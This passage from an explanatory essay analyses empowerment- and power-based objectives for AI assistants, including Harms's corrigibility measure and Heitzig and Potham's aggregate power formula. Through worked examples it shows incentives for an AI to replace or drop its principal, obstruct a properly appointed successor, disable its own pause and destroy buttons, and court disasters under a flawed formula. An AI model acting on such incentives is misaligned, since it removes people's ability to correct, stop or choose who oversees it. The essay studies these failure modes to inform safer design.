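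$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses after those actions, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the possible sequences.

If each action has only one possible result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. Suppose Ada can bring about 4 distinct results from her position at the hospital, while Ben could bring about 16 because he knows more suppliers and can negotiate contracts that she can't. Her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits and his is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If Ben had 16 order forms that led to only 4 different deliveries, his empowerment would also be 2 bits.

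Having more options doesn't help much if they are unreliable. Suppose Ben gets the result he intended 70% of the time, and otherwise gets one of the other 15 at random. His empowerment falls to 1.95 bits, slightly less than Ada has with 4 reliable options.

The person also has to notice the results. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. If Ben saw only a monthly summary that sorted his 16 results into 4 categories, he would have 2 bits of empowerment. Methods for assisting people usually drop this condition and use the state of the world instead of what the person perceives.

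### The seat or its occupant

A designer could tell the AI to maximise the empowerment of whoever holds the seat, or could name Ada. With $h_t$ for the occupant at step $t$, the two objectives are

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_{h_t}(s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{Ada}}(s_t).$$

The papers on empowerment discussed here don't consider a change of principal, so the comparison is an inference from their formulas. (Objectives can also add up power over several people, as in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), but here there is one principal at a time.)

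Under the first objective, replacing Ada with Ben gains 2 bits per period, or a discounted total of 20 bits with $\gamma = 0.9$, before subtracting any losses from the switch itself. Under the second, Ben's abilities add nothing to the score unless Ada can use them. If losing the seat takes away all her control over purchasing, her empowerment in that domain falls from 2 bits to 0, so the AI loses 2 bits per period by replacing her. It would lose the same amount if the board properly appointed Ben, so it has a reason to obstruct him, as it did under first-occupant scoring.

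The AI can also empower Ada without replacing her. Klyubin and colleagues say an agent can increase its own empowerment by moving to a part of the world where its actions have more reliable effects, or by modifying its sensors and actuators. For Ada, the first might mean better suppliers, and the second training or clearer reports. If training gives her Ben's 16 options, the AI no longer gains by replacing her.

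But if the training takes three periods and Ben is available now, waiting for Ada loses 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 bits. General improvements may not help her catch up either. A new catalogue that multiplies everyone's options by 4 gives Ada and Ben 2 more bits each, so he stays 2 bits ahead.

Neither objective depends on what Ben wants. Because channel capacity takes the maximum over all mixes of actions, Ben's 4 bits would be the same if he planned to order only gold-plated scissors. Klyubin and colleagues similarly observe that if an animal living in total darkness could produce a flash visible to its own eyes, evolution towards higher empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

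### How assistants estimate empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed empowerment as a way to give robots something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws without teaching them human language. They wanted a robot to preserve itself, protect its human partner and respond to the partner's actions, and they presented proof-of-principle scenarios. The robot protects the human by keeping the human's empowerment high, since an injured person can do less. To gauge its responsiveness, the robot can measure how much the human's actions influence its own state.

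If Ada can give the AI 4 commands that it responds to differently, her influence over it is 2 bits. The AI could increase this by learning to respond to more of her commands. If its objective referred to whoever is its principal, rather than to Ada specifically, it could also gain by finding a principal who already knew more commands.

Exact calculation works only in small models, so Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, looked for estimates that would work with real users. They add empowerment to an ordinary reward:

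$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on empowerment. They illustrate the idea with a robot that can open four doors. Opening B and C lets the person reach two new places. A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C, so opening them adds nothing. For someone small enough to fit through A, it would lead to a third place, and their choice of destinations would be worth 1.58 bits instead of 1. The subscript "human" in the formula doesn't settle whether the robot would gain by finding such a person.

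In one experiment, blocks trapped a simulated human in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move them. An assistant that inferred the human's goal from a list of two possibilities always succeeded when the list included the true goal, and the human needed 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the list, the success rate fell to 55%. The assistant sometimes put a block on the goal, and the human then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue about the goal. An assistant that maximised the human's empowerment needed no list and always succeeded, but the human took 4.8 steps.

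The assistant estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. Its designers assumed that every human could move into any free neighbouring square, so a fast walker and a slow one would get the same estimate in the same square, and the assistant would gain nothing by exchanging them. If a later version measured each person's speed, it could have an incentive to exchange the slow walker for the fast one, even with the same objective.

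For a second experiment, Du and colleagues needed to estimate empowerment fast enough to use while a person played *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. They simulated 10 random trajectories from each position and used the variance of the lander's final positions as a substitute for empowerment. Twenty participants each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with a bonus based on this measure and 50 with an otherwise similar copilot trained without the bonus. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

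Variance measures how far apart the results are, not how many there are. Suppose Ada can order 0, 10, 20 or 30 pallets of gloves, while Ben can order any whole number from 0 to 15. If each chooses at random, the variance is 125 for Ada and about 21 for Ben. The AI would prefer Ada by this measure, although Ben has 2 bits more empowerment. The substitute also assumes that random noise is small and the same everywhere. Otherwise, someone whose orders often went astray could look powerful because the results varied widely.

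The empowerment bonus doesn't depend on the pilot's skill either, since it comes from random trajectories of the lander. But the copilot also receives a reward for successful landings. In simulations without a copilot, an expert pilot landed 58% of the time, compared with 12% for a pilot that kept repeating its last action. A copilot that could choose its pilot would therefore have a reason to prefer the expert because of the landing reward, not the empowerment bonus.

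When Du and colleagues set $c_{\text{emp}}$ too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover instead of landing. A purchasing AI might similarly keep delaying contracts, because signing one closes off the alternatives, and so fail to get Ada her gloves.

### Counting only what people actually do

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) criticises the variance method because it doesn't necessarily help people achieve the goals they have. Its alternative, *effective empowerment*, uses the human's actual behaviour instead of the mix of actions that would maximise the mutual information:

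$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $a_t^H$ is the human's action, and $s^+$ is the state after a random number of further steps. The robot tries to give the human's current and later actions a large influence over the future.

The next table compares the two measures for a single purchasing decision, assuming that every order is reliable and its result lasts. Each version of Ben has the same 16 options.

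| Occupant | Usual behaviour | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Uses her 4 options equally | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Ben | Uses all 16 equally | 4.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Ben | Places one order 85% of the time and each of the others 1% | 4.0 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Ben | Always places the same order | 4.0 bits | 0.0 bits |

An AI that maximised effective empowerment for whoever held the seat would replace Ada only with the second row's Ben. This is an improvement if the other versions of Ben are unimaginative, but a Ben who always places the same order may know exactly what he wants. The mutual information is zero whenever the AI can perfectly predict an action from the present state, even if a lot depends on that action. Someone who chose among 16 options by rolling a die would score the full 4 bits. The measure therefore reflects people's wishes only through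 their behaviour, and the AI could prefer an erratic occupant to one with a settled policy.

The paper proves a link between effective empowerment and what people want. It models the human as noisily rational, and assumes that the possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states of the world (*skill coverage*) and that some pair of policies could reach every state (*ergodicity*). Under these assumptions, if the AI looks far enough ahead, maximising effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the human's average reward.

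The average is over possible reward functions, so a policy can raise it and still leave Ada worse off. If a policy would raise reward by 1 under nine of ten equally likely reward functions and lower it by 5 under the tenth, the average gain would be 0.4, but Ada's might be the tenth. In the paper, the distribution can represent a population of people with different objectives, but the robot can't choose among them. Skill coverage is also a strong assumption for a hospital, where nobody wants most of the possible states.

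A neural network estimates effective empowerment in large environments by learning to recognise which future states tend to follow which human actions. Robots trained with this method outperformed earlier ones on more complex versions of the block grid, and the method also worked in the cooking game Overcooked. In these experiments, the robot assists whoever is there, so the results don't show what it would do if it could choose whom to assist.

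### Empowering a designated principal

Potham and Harms narrow the AI's goal to empowering a designated principal to understand, guide, modify and control the AI. A large budget or a wide choice of suppliers counts only if it helps the principal do these things. The AI should preserve itself only as a tool for its principal, and a shutdown command overrides this self-preservation. Their paper is a research plan and reports no results from AI systems trained this way.

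Harms, who set out the idea in a series of essays in 2024, explicitly rejects empowering people in general. He worries that a powerful AI with that goal might make its principal superintelligent and turn the galaxy into a dictatorship before letting the principal switch it off. He also worries that it might remove the principal's love of lazy Sunday afternoons, because laziness makes the principal weaker.

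A principal's capability can still matter under the narrower objective. Suppose Ben is a software engineer who can read the AI's records and find its mistakes, while Ada can't. An AI that maximises its principal's ability to correct it, whoever that principal is, then has a reason to prefer Ben. In a debate that Liron Shapira moderated, Harms pointed out that bosses find it easier to control subordinates weaker than themselves, and that a superintelligence would far exceed its principal in power and knowledge. As the AI becomes more capable, it might therefore gain more by finding a principal capable enough to correct it.

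The word "designated" rules this out only if it means Ada herself, and not whoever the AI can persuade the board to designate.

### A formal measure of the principal's power

Potham and Harms suggest training AI systems on a formal measure of corrigibility, and cite one that Harms had published. It starts from a definition of power as the extent to which the world goes better by someone's values because they acted on those values:

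$$\text{power}(x) = \mathbb{E}[v(d)] - \mathbb{E}[v(d')].$$

Here $x$ is the environment, including the AI's behaviour, and $v$ and $v'$ are possible sets of values drawn from the same fixed distribution $Q$. In the first term, the person takes an action that suits $v$, leading to outcome $d$, and in the second they take an action that suits $v'$, leading to $d'$. The formula evaluates both outcomes using $v$. In both terms, anything that can read the person's values directly sees $v'$, so the difference between the terms depends on the person's actions.

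In Harms's example, a queen named Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Servants who deliver the right dish 70% of the time, and otherwise bring one of the other two at random, give her an expected value of 44.5. If she ordered according to random values, she would get 13.3. Her power, for these particular values, is the difference, about 31. With perfectly obedient servants, it rises to about 57. But if they read her body language and always bring her favourite dish, it falls to 0, because her orders make no difference.

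The same property makes a lenient overseer unattractive to the AI. If Ben approves everything the AI sends him, his decisions don't depend on his values, and his power is 0. Measured by channel capacity, he would still have 1 bit for each decision, because he *could* refuse. When a commenter asked why the AI wouldn't force its principal to order pizza if pizza were the easiest thing to provide, Harms similarly answered that an order that no longer depends on the principal's values gives them no power.

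A more capable Ben still scores higher than Ada. Suppose values for the possible results are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each person always picks their favourite among the results they can bring about. The expected value of that favourite is 4/5 for Ada, who has 4 options, and 16/17 for Ben, who has 16. Subtracting the formula's second term, which is 1/2 for both, gives Ada a power of 0.30 and Ben 0.44. If the formula applies to the seat, replacing Ada with Ben therefore gains 0.14.

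But Ben gains nothing from having easier values, because the formula averages over $Q$ regardless of what the occupant really wants. Harms chose a fixed distribution for this reason. Suppose there are only two possible wishes, cheap gloves and ethical gloves, worth 1 when satisfied and 0 otherwise, and the AI obeys every order. If we replaced the fixed distribution with the real probability $p$ that Ada wants ethical gloves, her power would be $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.18 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.50 at $p = 0.5$. The AI would then gain by making her wishes less predictable, or by replacing her with someone whose wishes it couldn't guess. If $Q$ gives both wishes equal weight, power is 0.50 for any $p$.

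A fixed $Q$ removes the reward for changing someone's values as such, but doesn't discourage the AI from doing so on the way to greater power. Harms therefore multiplies empowerment by a measure of similarity:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

Empowerment here means the increase in expected power compared with a policy $\pi_0$ of doing nothing. The similarity is 1 if the principal's values have the same probabilities under both policies, and 0 if the two distributions don't overlap. Harms suggests $e^{-D}$ as one version, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

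Suppose Ada would have a power of 0.20 if the AI did nothing, and good assistance would increase it to 0.30. Helping her scores the 0.10 increase times a similarity of 1, which is 0.10. Installing Ben as principal would increase the principal's power by 0.24, to 0.44. If Ada wants ethical gloves with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.1, their similarity is about 0.17, so installing him scores only 0.04 and the AI keeps Ada. But if Ben shares her values, installing him scores 0.24 and the AI replaces her. The similarity term therefore discourages replacing a principal with someone whose values differ, but doesn't discourage replacing her with a more capable person who shares her values.

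If the board would have appointed Ben without the AI's involvement, $P(V \mid \pi_0)$ already reflects his values, and the AI loses nothing on similarity by accepting him. This baseline becomes less reliable over longer periods. Harms notes that if the AI did nothing, its principal would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement AI then changed the principal's values, the original AI would be rewarded for producing the same change. At the hospital, an AI could be rewarded for removing Ada if a rival's product would have removed her anyway.

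### Successors and unclear principals

Harms's measure covers one principal at one time. If the AI instead averages corrigibility over every moment, it may refuse to spend resources or shut down, because the principal at some later moment might want the resources spent differently or might want the AI's help. Harms prefers to give most of the weight to the moment the AI believes to be the present. A commenter objected that the AI might then modify itself to serve today's principal forever. Harms replied that a corrigible AI should warn its principal about this possibility, but accepted that his formula would make the AI comply if today's principal said they wanted to be served above all their future selves, as Ada might well want in the week before she retires.

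He describes the intended behaviour through stories about an AI called Cora and her principal, Prince. If Prince dies without naming a successor, Cora completes any order in progress, leaves a note and shuts down. If he has appointed one, she becomes corrigible to that person. Prince can also add his friend Harry as a second principal, after Cora has warned him of the risks. When Harry later tells her to stop serving Prince, she refuses, because Prince hasn't agreed.

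But when Harry orders her to shut down so that he can alter her, she shouts to wake Prince, checks that Harry means it, and then obeys. So although she refused when Harry asked her directly to exclude Prince, he may still be able to take over by switching her off. Harms leaves the two men to settle the dispute without her help.

In these stories, principals choose their own successors. But the board may instead dismiss Ada, and she may say it had no right to. An AI that followed her would resist a legitimate decision, and it could follow the board only if it already had the board as a principal above her. Potham and Harms list democratic governance and oversight by teams as subjects for later research.

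### What Harms concedes

About a year after publishing the measure, Harms reported that it would reward an AI for ruining the world. The minus sign causes this. Suppose the AI can read Ada's wishes as well as her orders. It could obey any order that doesn't match her wishes and cause a disaster whenever an order does match.

In the example with two kinds of gloves, suppose a disaster is worth −1 to Ada whatever she wants. In the first term, half the time Ada's order matches the wishes that the AI reads, so the expected value is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. In the second, it always matches, so the expected value is −1. Her power is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1, compared with 0.5 with an AI that simply obeys. In practice, people's orders usually match their wishes, so the AI would nearly always cause the disaster.

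Harms considers deleting the second term. This would remove the reward for disasters, but when an order is ambiguous, the AI may pursue whatever most possible values would favour, such as acquiring more power until the principal clarifies. The preference for capable principals would also remain, because Ada would score 0.80 and Ben 0.94, still a difference of 0.14. Harms also considers adding another layer of hypothetical values, but finds that version more complicated and no closer to the ordinary meaning of power. He recommends abandoning the formula except as a cautionary tale.

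His other two concessions are about training. He had hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help its developers make it more corrigible, so that small errors would correct themselves. Potham and Harms present the same hypothesis. He now says that two AI systems can behave almost identically and still need very different internal designs, so the last improvement might require building a new kind of system. He also expects developers to run out of visible faults long before they have fixed the underlying ones. An engineer who gets rid of a strange noise in an engine can run the engine to check that it works, but the effects of testing a superintelligent AI might be impossible to undo.

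He credits Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with helping persuade him on both points. In the debate, Gillen agreed that corrigibility is a very good target but argued that finding and patching failures one at a time is a poor way to reach it. Harms still considers corrigibility the least bad goal for companies that insist on building superintelligence, though he thinks they should stop. He argued that choosing this goal would leave them with perhaps five problems to solve instead of six.

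## What if the objective adds up the interests of many people?

A designer who doesn't want the AI to choose between Ada and Ben could tell it to serve both, along with the nurses, the patients and everyone else its purchases affect. The score then depends on who holds the seat and also on the *roster*, the list of people whose power or satisfaction the objective adds up.

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, who co-wrote the research plan with Harms, proposed an objective of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and tested it in a small simulation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026) revised the objective and derived most of it from axioms. The formulas below follow the later version.

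### From goals to bits

The AI in this model neither knows nor guesses what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that each person might have, and predicts how they would behave if they had each one. A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they wanted. Person $h$'s *goal-attainment capability* for goal $g$ is 1 if the world is already in such a state. Otherwise it is

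$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and it is 0 if the world's history ends before the person gets there. This makes it a discounted probability of success. If Ada would have an 80% chance of getting ethical gloves in one step's time, and no chance after that, her capability for that goal with $\gamma_h = 0.9$ is 0.72.

The next formula combines a person's capabilities into their individual power, in bits:

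$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and the paper suggests $\zeta = 2$. Ignoring delay, someone who can choose between two certain results has $\log_2(1 + 1) = 1$ bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. Channel capacity would give both people 1 bit, because the result still reveals which coin the second person chose.

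Axioms determine most of this form. If a comparison between two situations mustn't depend on goals that are equally attainable in both, power has to come from a sum over goals. If delaying every goal equally mustn't reverse a comparison, each term has to be $C$ raised to a constant exponent, and a preference for reliability makes that exponent greater than 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's powers in two unconnected parts of the world add up. The axioms leave several candidates for $C$ itself, and Heitzig and Potham picked the simplest.

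### Adding up people

The total power of everyone on the roster $\mathcal{H}$ at one moment is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where a higher $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. With $\xi = 1$, each term is 1 divided by the person's effective number of attainable goals. Suppose Ada can reliably attain 2 goals and Ben 8, so that she has 1 bit and he has 3. The sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, and $P$ is about 0.68. Even if Ben became infinitely powerful, $P$ would rise only to 1.

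These axioms lead to the formula for $P$:

- Names don't matter, and a comparison doesn't depend on people whose power is the same in both situations. This makes the total depend on a sum of the same function of each person's power.
- Adding an infinitely powerful person changes nothing, so that function approaches 0 as power grows.
- Delaying everyone's goals equally doesn't reverse a comparison. This narrows the function to a few types, including exponentials.
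- Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. Alternatively, some losses to one person are too great for any gain by an equally powerful person to offset. Either requirement leaves only the negative exponential.
- When there is only one person, their powers in unconnected parts of the world add up, which again gives the logarithm.

With $\xi = 1$, nothing the AI could do for Ben would make up for taking Ada's last bit. But the gains of two colleagues with 1 bit each could together outweigh her loss, if taking her last bit left each of them with more than 2 bits. The paper proves that the protection holds against up to $2^{\xi} - 1$ such colleagues, so $\xi = 10$ would protect her against 1,023 of them. A large hospital would need a high $\xi$ to guarantee everyone a minimum.

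The AI also has to weigh the present against the future. Its long-term objective is

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big],$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the AI's discount factor, $\eta$ sets its aversion to inequality between moments, and $\rho$ its aversion to uncertainty. It then maximises this objective *softly*, which means that it usually picks better actions but doesn't always pick the best. An action with value $Q$ has a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, so at $\beta_r = 5$ the AI is 32 times as likely to take an action that is better by 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because the formula probably misses some aspects of power, which a perfect maximiser might drive to extremes.

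### Who gets the seat when everyone counts?

Neither paper considers a change of principal, so the following calculations are inferences from the formulas. Suppose Ada and Ben both stay on the roster, with 1 and 3 bits of their own, and the purchasing seat adds 2 bits to whoever holds it. With Ada in the seat, both have 3 bits and $P$ is 2. With Ben in the seat, Ada has 1 bit, Ben has 5, and $P$ is 0.91. The AI prefers Ada because she starts with fewer bits, whereas an AI that maximised the occupant's empowerment would prefer Ben.

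The result can change if the seat affects other people. Suppose the roster also includes ten patients, who have 2 bits each when Ada does the purchasing and 3 bits each when Ben does. $P$ is then −1.46 with Ada and −0.83 with Ben, so the AI prefers Ben. Capability now matters again because of its effect on the patients.

The AI might also prefer the two people to share the role of principal. Heitzig and Potham show that it would split a resource equally between two people if each unit adds the same number of bits. If the resource is worth much more undivided, the AI may give all of it to one person. They don't apply this to authority, but authority over a purchasing budget could be worth much more undivided if sharing it means both people must agree.

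### If the roster can change

Both papers treat the set of people as fixed. If an AI could alter the roster, or if someone's death or dismissal removed them from it, the same formula would have a very different effect. With $\xi = 1$:

| Situation | Sum over the roster | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ada has 1 bit, Ben has 3 | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| Ada stays on the roster with 0 bits | 1.125 | −0.17 |
| Ada drops off the roster | 0.125 | 3.00 |
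| Ben drops off the roster | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Nobody is on the roster | 0 | infinite |

Taking away Ada's last bit of power lowers $P$ by 0.85, but removing her from the roster raises it by 2.32. Removing Ben raises it by only 0.32, so the AI gains most by removing the person with the least power, whom the formula is supposed to protect.

Adding a person with finite power must lower $P$, because $P$ always rises with each person's power and, by axiom, adding an infinitely powerful person leaves $P$ unchanged. Adding a person with 1 bit of power lowers $P$ as much as reducing Ada's power from 1 bit to 0. The AI would therefore have a reason to discourage hiring or births.

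Soft maximisation gives Ada little protection. With $\eta = \rho = 1$ and $\beta_r = 5$, the AI would be 3,125 times as likely to drop her permanently as to leave her on the roster, if the two actions were otherwise the same.

With a fixed roster, Ada still counts after losing everything. Her power can't fall below 0 bits, because the world is always in some state that she might have wanted. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that can offer a person a pill that causes a permanent coma, in which the person can attain only one goal, staying alive. If the person could effectively attain 100 goals while awake, and the discount factor is 0.99, the AI offers the pill only if the chance that they take it is below about one in a million. But if a comatose person no longer counted, the AI would gain from the coma.

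*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lists two related open issues, population ethics (how to compare outcomes that contain different people) and who counts as human. According to the paper, these would arise "in very large contexts". But the example with Ada and Ben needs only two people, so these issues could also arise in a small deployment.

One possible remedy is for the objective to add up $1 - 2^{-\xi I_h}$ instead. For a fixed roster, this ranks the situations at any one moment exactly as $P$ does. Ada and Ben together score 0.5 + 0.875 = 1.375, and dropping Ada would lower the total by 0.5. But the AI would gain by adding anyone with more than 0 bits, so it might fill the roster with people who have very little power.

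Averaging $2^{-\xi I_h}$ over the roster before taking the logarithm would remove the gain from dropping Ben, but the AI would still gain 1.32 by dropping Ada. Fixing the roster permanently at the start would remove the incentive, but it would also leave out every nurse who joins later and every child not yet born.

The roster matters even if power isn't the AI's main objective. The 2026 paper suggests an AI that assists its current principal but may not take actions it expects to reduce long-term human power below the present level. If the roster could change, an action that dropped Ada and cut Ben's power from 3 bits to 1 would raise $P$ from 0.68 to 1, so the constraint would allow it.

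### Which overseer would this AI prefer?

Suppose the list of people counted is fixed. The formula doesn't use anyone's actual wishes, so the AI gains nothing by finding an overseer who is easier to satisfy. But the formula does depend on how well each person would pursue a goal. Heitzig and Potham remark that if a person's rationality varies between states, the AI has an incentive to choose states where that person is more rational. It might let Ada rest before a major decision, or shorten the forms she has to fill in.

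The AI might also prefer a more rational overseer. In the paper's model of choice, someone with rationality $\beta_h$ picks the right one of $k$ options with probability $e^{\beta_h}/(e^{\beta_h} + k - 1)$. Suppose the overseer has six options. Ada, the current overseer, has $\beta_h = 2$, so she chooses correctly 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. Ben, with $\beta_h = 3$, would choose correctly 80% of the time and have 1.94 bits. If whichever of them is not the overseer has 0 bits, $P$ is −0.55 with Ada as overseer and −0.33 with Ben, so the AI gains 0.22 by replacing Ada with Ben.

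The AI could sometimes help Ada by offering her fewer options. With $\zeta = 2$, a person has the most power with about $e^{\beta_h} - 1$ options, which is 6 for Ada and 19 for Ben. An AI that maximised channel capacity would instead give both as many options as possible.

The papers also analyse an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A single person can attain more with the AI's help than without it. The AI assumes fixed probabilities that this person will press each button whenever possible. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* finds that for most combinations of these numbers, the AI disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It usually keeps the pause button working, because being able to pause the AI is a form of power. But it disables that button too if the person is too likely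 to use it, or would lose too much while the AI was paused.

Each working button adds to a person's power, but the person loses the AI's help each time they press it. For any given setting of the buttons, the AI's objective is therefore higher when the overseer is less likely to press them. Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, this AI isn't trying to learn Ada's wishes, so it gains no useful information when she presses a button.

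However, the AI wouldn't necessarily prefer someone who never presses a button. In the full formula, a person's capability depends on what they would do under each possible goal. If Ben wouldn't pause the AI even when he wanted it paused, the pause button gives him no power. The ideal overseer for this AI would be able to stop it competently but would hardly ever want to. The button analysis doesn't capture this because it counts the extra options however likely the person is to use them.

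The analysis also assumes that nothing replaces a destroyed AI. If the hospital would immediately install an equally helpful one, Ada would lose little by destroying the first, and the AI would have much less reason to disable the button.

### One person and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small gridworld with a robot and one simulated human, who couldn't get through a locked door. The human wanted to reach a particular square on the far side, but the robot didn't know this and treated every open square as a possible goal. The robot learned by trial and error, keeping a table of estimated values for its actions in each state. The experiment used $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$, $\eta = 1.1$ and $\beta_r = 5$.

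In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way so the human could pass. Opening the door gave the human access to many more squares, which produced the largest increase in power. The robot received no other reward for these steps.

The result shows that the objective can produce useful help without any knowledge of the person's goal. The test had only one person, so $P$ is simply $\xi I_h$, and the result can't show how the objective weighs one person's power against another's. The robot also never had to choose an overseer or respond to a shutdown button. Heitzig and Potham present the test as a proof of concept. They call for independent attempts to break the approach and for experiments with real people in larger environments.

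### Assistance games with several principals

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that acts for $N$ humans, each with a private reward function. The robot tries to maximise a combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the minimum, and learns about these rewards from what people do. But each person wants the robot to serve their own interests, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and people may act misleadingly to influence the robot.

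Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to this problem. If people care little about their demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards, a deterministic rule is safe from such manipulation only if it puts one person in charge or allows just two outcomes. Using a simulated grid, they calculated how one person could mislead a standard learning method when the two people wanted quite different things. When the two people's wishes overlapped more, honest behaviour worked best.

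A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), looks for ways to encourage honesty. If people's demonstrations also have direct consequences for them, they lose something by lying. In a vote with three voters and three options, when the vote had no direct consequences, a voter with any of one third of the possible preferences could gain by lying. This fell to one ninth when the voter cared as much about the direct consequences as about the robot's action.

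These results concern humans who manipulate the robot. In both papers the list of humans is fixed, so we have to infer what a robot would do if it could change the list. Suppose the AI can serve only one person in each period. As before, it satisfies Ada at 0.60 or Ben at 0.95, and the other at 0.10. The best scores available are:

| Rule | Both on the roster | Ben only | Ada only | Ben and Carl, who shares his tastes |
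|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.90 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

With the average or the minimum, the AI gains by dropping either person, and gains most by dropping Ada. The sum and the average can give different answers about who should be included, although the same action is always best under both when the set of people is fixed. Because of that overlap, a designer might treat them as interchangeable, as the first of these papers does when it switches from a sum to an average.

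Under the sum, the AI has a reason to keep Ada only because she gets 0.10 when it serves Ben. Subtracting 0.20 from everyone's utility wouldn't change anyone's choices, but Ada would then contribute −0.10 and the AI would gain by dropping her. All three rules also favour replacing her with Carl. An AI that could choose its principals would look for people who agree with each other.

One version of the game in the first paper comes closer to letting the robot choose its principal. In each round, the robot either chooses an action itself or hands control to one of the humans and watches what they choose. Its objective still counts everyone's interests, so picking a human determines whom it learns from without changing whom it serves.

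Fickinger and colleagues measure the robot by its *regret*, the gap between the best possible average satisfaction and the average satisfaction it achieves. If people always choose their favourites, and the robot learns for a while and then settles on one action, regret is zero with one person but can grow in proportion to the number of rounds with several. People's choices reveal which options they like best but not how strongly they like them, which the robot needs to know to find a good compromise. A developer who judged an AI by its regret would therefore give it another reason to reduce the roster to one person.

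In practice, it may not be clear who the principals are. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The follow-up paper describes this partly as a conflict between two sets of principals, since Tay's creators wanted it to imitate a normal person and its users wanted entertainment. The pranksters also sent many extreme messages, which made their wishes count for more even though nobody had removed Microsoft as a principal.

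### People left off the roster

An AI that drops Ada can harm her without being hostile to her. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to a bystander when an assistant works only for someone else. Its example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, so other people can't arrange their own work.

They measure people's influence by effective empowerment. The assistant learns a policy $\pi_A$ that maximises this quantity for its user. To find the effect on the bystander, they compare it with a reference assistant, $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$, which might act at random:

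$$D_B = J_B^E(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B^E(\pi_A).$$

Here $J_B^E$ is the bystander's total discounted empowerment over time. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

The paper proves a condition under which this must happen. Some actions help the user but harm the bystander. Suppose the assistant takes such actions a discounted total of 10 more times than the reference assistant does, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits each time. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits from these actions, and ends up worse off unless the assistant's other behaviour makes up for the loss.

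The experiments use randomly generated grids with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. In some versions the assistant has a body and pushes or pulls boxes, and in others it can move any box from a distance. Clearing a path for the user can block the bystander.

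Depending on the conditions, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the environments. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective on the same grids, so the layouts alone don't explain it. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that with the right objective, greater capability could let an assistant help its user with less harm to others.

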